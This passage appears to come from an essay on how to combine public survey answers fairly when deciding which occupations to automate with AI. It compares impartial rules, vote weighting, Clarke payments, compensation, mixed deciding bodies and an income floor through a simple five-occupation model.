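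Correcting only the workers' bias can make a survey's result less fair. Suppose an impartial person would rate the automation of accounting at 60. Accountants rate it at 50 and an equal number of clients rate it at 70, so the average is 60. If only the accountants list the weaknesses of their case, and this moves their rating to 60, the average rises to 65, which is further from the impartial rating.

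In the bargaining experiment, plaintiffs and defendants both listed the weaknesses in their own cases. Clients who want AI to do their taxes should likewise have to consider what happens when it makes a mistake, and employers should have to consider what their staff would lose. A manager who wants AI to replace her bookkeepers should also have to say whether the rule she used to justify this would let AI replace managers.

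## Which ways of combining answers are fair to affected workers?

Organisers still have to turn the answers into a decision, however carefully they word the questions. In the model with five equal occupations, each accountant loses *L* if accounting is automated, and everyone else gains 1. The total gain exceeds the total loss if *L* is 3 but not if *L* is 6, yet a majority vote passes automation by 80% to 20% in both cases. Organisers could instead exclude some votes, adjust or weight votes, make the winners compensate the losers, or have workers give evidence to a separate body that decides.

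### Ignoring people's votes on their own work

An obvious remedy for partiality is to stop people from judging their own case. Economists call a rule *impartial* if people can't use their answers to help themselves. The idea goes back to *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which is about how business partners could share a profit when they disagree about who deserves what. Under its rule, each partner compares only the others, and her answer has no effect on her own share.

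A town could use this method to divide a fund among accountants, nurses and translators who have lost their jobs to AI. The accountants' share would be

1 / (1 + *N* + *T*),

where *N* is how many times as much as the accountants the nurses deserve, according to the translators, and *T* is how many times as much the translators deserve, according to the nurses. If the translators answer 2 and the nurses answer 1, the accountants get 25%, whatever they themselves think. When the three groups' opinions fit together, the shares add up to 100%. If the accountants say that nurses and translators deserve the same, the opinions conflict, and the town pays out only 98% of the fund. With four or more groups, other rules always pay out everything.

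Choosing a single winner is harder because, even if people can't vote for themselves, someone who is tied with a rival can win by withdrawing her vote from the rival. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, construct rules that prevent this. They also prove that no such rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person whom everyone else nominates will win.

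These rules assume that people care only about their own share or their own chance of the prize, and not about what happens among the others. This assumption fails for automation. If organisers ignore the accountants' votes on accounting, the proposal passes by 100% to 0% instead of 80% to 20%, whether *L* is 3, 6 or 600, because only the accountants lose from it and everyone else gains 1.

The result isn't even impartial in the economists' sense. Moulin's *Impartial Peer Evaluation* defines a rule as impartial if people's answers never influence the parts of a decision that matter to them. Clients' votes on accounting influence what they pay for it, so organisers would have to ignore those votes too, which in the model would leave no votes to count. The method suits questions in which outsiders have little at stake, such as how to divide the compensation fund.

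### Adjusting for the effect of one's own occupation

Organisers could keep the accountants' answers but subtract *g*, the average effect of judging one's own work. In the earlier example of nurses and accountants, *g* was −15, so the adjustment would raise the accountants' rating for automating accounting from 50 to 65 and the nurses' rating for automating nursing from 20 to 35.

This adjustment changes little in a representative sample. In the earlier town with 20 nurses among 1,000 adults, average support for automating nursing would rise only from 29.8 to 30.1. The adjustment matters more when people report what they stand to gain or lose. In the five-occupation model, an accountant's result from automating accounting is *L* + 1 lower than an outsider's. Removing that difference turns her loss into a gain of 1. The adjusted total for five people, one from each occupation, is then +5 whatever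 *L* is, although the true total is +1 if *L* is 3 and −2 if *L* is 6.

The adjustment also removes knowledge along with bias. Suppose that 9 of the accountants' 15 points come from fear for their income and 6 from errors they have seen AI make. If clients knew about the errors, they would lower their own ratings by 6 points, so the right correction for that part of the gap would be to lower the clients' ratings rather than raise the accountants'. But organisers can't work out from *g* alone how the 15 points divide.

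Individual workers can lose out as well. If an accountant put her own interests aside and rated accounting 65, the organisers would still change her rating to 80.

The adjustment is easier to defend for moral judgements that people make after reading the same evidence, because differences in knowledge then probably explain less of the remaining gap. It makes little sense for wishes, because wanting to keep one's salary is not an error.

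### Weighting votes by what people have at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They think equal votes show equal respect only when people have about the same amount at stake.

Under their principle, an accountant's vote on accounting would count *L* times as much as an outsider's. Like the earlier weighted votes, this gives the right answer whether *L* is 3 or 6.

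Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove, more generally, that if each person's vote is weighted by how much the decision changes their welfare, and everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the highest total welfare wins. The total can give extra importance to people who are badly off. Suppose two workers would each lose $20,000 a year, one from an income of $30,000 and the other from $200,000. If we measure welfare by the logarithm of income, the poorer worker's vote counts about ten times as much.

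Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each person's vote only by how much the decision affects them, without using the weights to pursue social justice. They also reject Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power, which people would spread over the decisions that affect them.

Equal totals work in the five-occupation model because everyone has the same amount at stake overall. They can fail when some people have no job to lose. Suppose half of the population is retired, the other half is split evenly among the five occupations, and *L* is 10. For every ten people, automating accounting gives nine people a gain of 1 and one accountant a loss of 10, so the proposal should fail. But retired people have only five equal gains at stake, so each puts 20% of her voting power behind automating accounting.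 Each accountant puts 71% of hers against it, and each of the other workers puts 7% behind it. The proposal passes by about 1.3 votes to 0.7 for every ten people.

Angell and Huseby respond to the worry that weighting votes by stake would give the rich more votes because they own more. They reply that a large sum of money is not the same as a strong interest. A billionaire may lose millions on an investment and still have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose the place their way of life depends on. This is a good reply, but it means organisers can't work out people's stakes from their finances. They can't just ask people how strongly they feel either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings alone do not justify extra power.

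### The incentive to exaggerate

If organisers rely on what people say they would lose, accountants who would lose 3 can claim 6 and block the proposal. Clients can respond by claiming they would each gain 2.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that AI companies face the same problem when they train models on people's choices. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), raters can exaggerate by changing how often they choose one answer over another, which the training method treats as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. If raters can express only which answer they prefer, training approaches a rule that decides each issue separately, and nobody gains by misreporting. But in the five-occupation model, voting on each issue separately left everyone at −2. Feedback that leaves out how much accountants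 would lose is harder to manipulate, but it also can't protect them.

The economist Edward Clarke proposed a way to make people report their stakes honestly. Everyone states how much money a proposal is worth to them, and it passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose answer changes the result then pays what that change costs everyone else.

With one person from each of the five occupations, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 if *L* is 6, so the proposal fails. Without the accountant's answer it would have passed and given the others 4, so she pays 4, which is still better for her than losing 6. If *L* is 3, she could block the proposal by claiming 6, but she would pay 4 to avoid a loss of 3, so here too she does best by telling the truth.

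The rule gives the right result in both cases, but it's hard to call fair to the accountant, who has to pay 4 to keep a job she already has. Organisers can't give her payment to the other four, because those four would then have a reason to overstate their gains and increase what she pays. A bus driver with no savings may be unable to pay, while a rich passenger can offer a large sum for a small convenience. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making*, suggest a different standard, which allows each person to impose the same cost on the rest of society.

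Groups can also cheat together, and a trade union could easily arrange this. If two of ten people are accountants and *L* is 3, the proposal should pass, because the total gain of 8 exceeds the total loss of 6. If both accountants claim to lose 20, the proposal fails, and it would still fail if the organisers ignored either one's claim. Neither accountant has changed the result alone, so neither pays.

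Researchers have proposed similar payments for people who rate AI answers, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes payments as often impractical and offers a method without them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), preventing manipulation this way may produce a final model that serves people's preferences less well.

### Letting the groups agree on weights

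Organisers can avoid measuring each person's stake by asking the people involved how much say each group should have. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project at a food charity in Pittsburgh, did this. The charity's dispatchers decided which organisation should receive each food donation, and the charity wanted an algorithm to take over part of that work. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each built a model of their own judgement, mostly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

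Fifteen participants said how to divide the votes. On average they gave the staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Almost everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share.

Participants gave the most votes to the staff, whose own work the project was partly automating. Their reason was that the staff ran the service and knew it best, not that the staff had the most to lose. But the staff were voting on which charities should get food, not on whether an algorithm should choose, and the dispatchers kept the final decision. The people who ate the food had no votes, although staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them.

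When the researchers applied the algorithm to 1,760 past donations, it spread them more evenly and sent more to poor areas, without longer trips. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as a sign that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the project's voting method could also combine the choices of AI models that different people contribute. But the few participants were volunteers who broadly agreed that food should go where people needed it, and accountants and their clients would have less in common.

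In the five-occupation model, accountants need more than four times an outsider's weight to block a proposal. If people in the other four occupations set the weights after seeing the proposal, they have a strong incentive to refuse them that much. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, has citizens set weights before the algorithm runs. Setting weights before anyone knows which occupations will be considered would make it harder for people to choose weights that favor themselves.

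### Making the winners pay

Organisers could also let a proposal pass only if the people who gain from it compensate those who lose. Suppose four outsiders each gain 1 and an accountant loses *L*. If *L* is 3, each outsider can pay her 0.75, which cancels her loss and leaves each of them with 0.25. If *L* is 6, their combined gain of 4 can't cover her loss, so the proposal fails.

This works even when people vote on each occupation separately. If *L* is 3 and all five proposals pass, everyone breaks even on their own job and keeps 0.25 from each of the other four, for a total of +1, the same result as a single vote on the whole package.

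Compensation does better than the package vote when occupations differ in size. In the earlier example with *L* = 6, automating only the three small occupations, each 10% of the population, gave the highest total but left 70% of people at +3 and the rest at −4. With compensation, each outsider pays 0.67 per proposal, so members of the two large occupations end at +1 and everyone else at +0.67.

The people who gain from automation have to actually compensate the workers who lose from it. Economists often use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could do so. Automating the work of the town's five accountants would pass that test, but the accountants would still lose their whole income. Organisers also have to find out who receives the gains. If an accounting firm keeps its old prices after replacing its staff, the firm, not its clients, should pay the compensation.

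Working out each person's loss is difficult too. Suppose again that 60% of accountants would lose 1 and the other 40% would lose 6. The average loss is 3, but paying everyone 3 leaves the first group 2 ahead and the second 3 behind. If organisers offer more to people who lose more, everyone has a reason to claim a loss of 6.

Money may also fail to replace what a job provides. If an accountant would give up her work for 120% of her salary, organisers can count that larger amount as her loss. But one in five workers in Jacobs's survey refused even that much. Some of them might accept a higher offer, but others might refuse any amount. If nobody may lose their job without feeling fully compensated, one person who would refuse any amount, or pretends she would, has a veto. If organisers pay a fixed amount instead, people who care most about the work itself remain worse off.

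### Workers give evidence and others decide

Moulin observes that only experts know enough to judge specialised work, but that their interests conflict when they judge each other. Organisers can respond by having workers explain what the job involves and what they would lose, while a mixed body decides.

Testimony supplies information that votes leave out. A client who thinks accountants would lose 3 may learn that they would lose 6. But she can still vote for her own gain of 1, so the other members of a mixed body could outvote its accountants, just as the public would. Members need instructions to compare everyone's gains and losses, and they should have to show how they did so. For local decisions, two towns could swap panels, so that each panel hears the other town's accountants and clients but has nothing to gain or lose from the decision.

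Workers should also be able to demand a reasoned answer to their objections. If accountants say AI misses deductions, the deciding body should explain whether it tested this and what it found. If they say they would lose their income, it should say how much compensation they will get or why they will get none.

Reasons may help people who lose a vote accept the decision, but they don't make it fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups that voted on three policies about work, including a $30 minimum wage. One group first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Another saw a chart of other people's predicted views and could listen to clips from their interviews. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. The researchers then told every participant that each decision had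 gone against them.

People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations among those who had not been interviewed, and understood the decision better. They were also somewhat more willing to go along with it, but this effect could be close to zero. Their support for the policies hardly changed. Being interviewed made people feel more heard, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust to about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. An accountant who has described her working life to a panel may likewise resent its decision more than an accountant who was never interviewed.

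One participant objected to a decision justified only by the majority's support, saying, "That's not a reason." Others wanted to see the vote and know how to challenge or change the result.

Nobody in the experiment lost money or a job. More worryingly, trust rose even though the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance and chosen who appeared in the chart so that the majority always seemed to disagree with the participant. A company could presumably use a similar display to get workers to accept a decision it had already made, so organisers shouldn't treat trust as proof that a process was fair.

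### A floor that no majority can remove

Organisers can forbid certain losses whatever rule they use to combine answers. Angell and Huseby base voting rights partly on people's equal moral worth, which they think forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others except in extreme cases. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see many rights as protecting people in matters where only they have a stake. Clients gain when AI replaces accountants, so rights of this kind wouldn't cover those job losses. A guaranteed minimum income, though, would protect a vital interest without letting accountants block every change.

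In the five-occupation model, the floor might limit anyone's loss from a proposal to 1. If *L* is 3, the four outsiders have to pay an accountant a total of 2. Each keeps 0.5 and has reason to vote yes. If *L* is 6, they have to pay her 5, which is more than their combined gain, so they vote no. With this floor, a simple majority gives the right answer in both cases.

In the town with five accountants, the floor might be 80% of their former salary. This would cost $240,000 a year, or $120 for each of the 2,000 households, which would still save $130 each. Organisers would need to know only what the accountants earn before and after, not how much they enjoy accounting.

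An income floor of 150% of salary would amount to a veto on automation in some occupations, while a floor of 10% would protect almost nobody. The same floor should apply to every occupation, or workers in the better organised ones will secure a higher one for themselves. Patients and clients need protection too, so if AI would save lives in radiology, the floor should guarantee radiologists' income without keeping the AI out of hospitals.

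The table compares the rules:

| Rule | What it corrects | Right result in the model? | Whom it silences | What organisers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore votes on own work | Workers' partiality | Only if *L* = 3 | Affected workers | Occupations |
| Statistical adjustment | Workers' average partiality | Only if *L* = 3 | Affected workers, even impartial ones | Occupations and many ratings of own work |
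| Weight by stake | Majorities with little at stake | Both cases | People with small stakes | How much each person gains or loses |
| Clarke's rule | Exaggeration by individuals | Both cases | People who can't afford to pay | Each person's stake in money |
| Compensation | Losses that winners ignore | Both cases | People whose loss money can't replace | Gains, losses and who should pay |
| Testimony and a mixed body | Outsiders' ignorance | Depends on the members | Workers, in the final vote | What workers know and would lose |
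| A floor with a majority vote | Severe losses | Both cases, if set well | Majorities that want to go below it | Who would fall below it |

### A workable sequence

No single rule provides both honest information and protection from large losses, so a public-input project would have to combine several. A government deciding how far to automate five public services could proceed as follows:

1. Set the floor and the compensation rule before announcing which occupations are under discussion.
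2. Survey people inside and outside each occupation with the same questions. Publish both groups' answers separately and don't adjust them.
3. Interview workers and clients about the job and what they stand to gain or lose. Test the factual claims, for instance by giving AI old tax returns whose errors are known.
4. Have a mixed body consider all five occupations together. It may approve automation only where the gains are large enough to pay for the floor and the agreed compensation.
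5. Publish the votes, the estimated gains and losses, and a reply to each group's main objections. Give workers a set period in which to challenge the reply.
6. After a year, compare the workers' actual losses with the estimates, correct the payments and reconsider any decision that rested on a bad estimate.

The survey and interviews are fairly cheap. At the $10 an hour that Fulay and colleagues paid, it would cost $5,000 to pay 1,500 people for a 20-minute survey and about $1,900 to pay 250 workers for 45-minute interviews. Using AI interviewers, the team completed more than 90 interviews in two days. Recruiting people from small occupations and paying staff to check what they say would add to the cost. The mixed body is likely to be the largest expense before compensation. Fulay and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often have room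 for only 100–200 people.

Delay also causes losses. If *L* is 3 and the model's figures are yearly, everyone loses 1 for each year spent consulting about all five occupations. *The Right to AI* warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing, so a government that has no money for compensation, or has already decided, should say so before it consults 250 workers.
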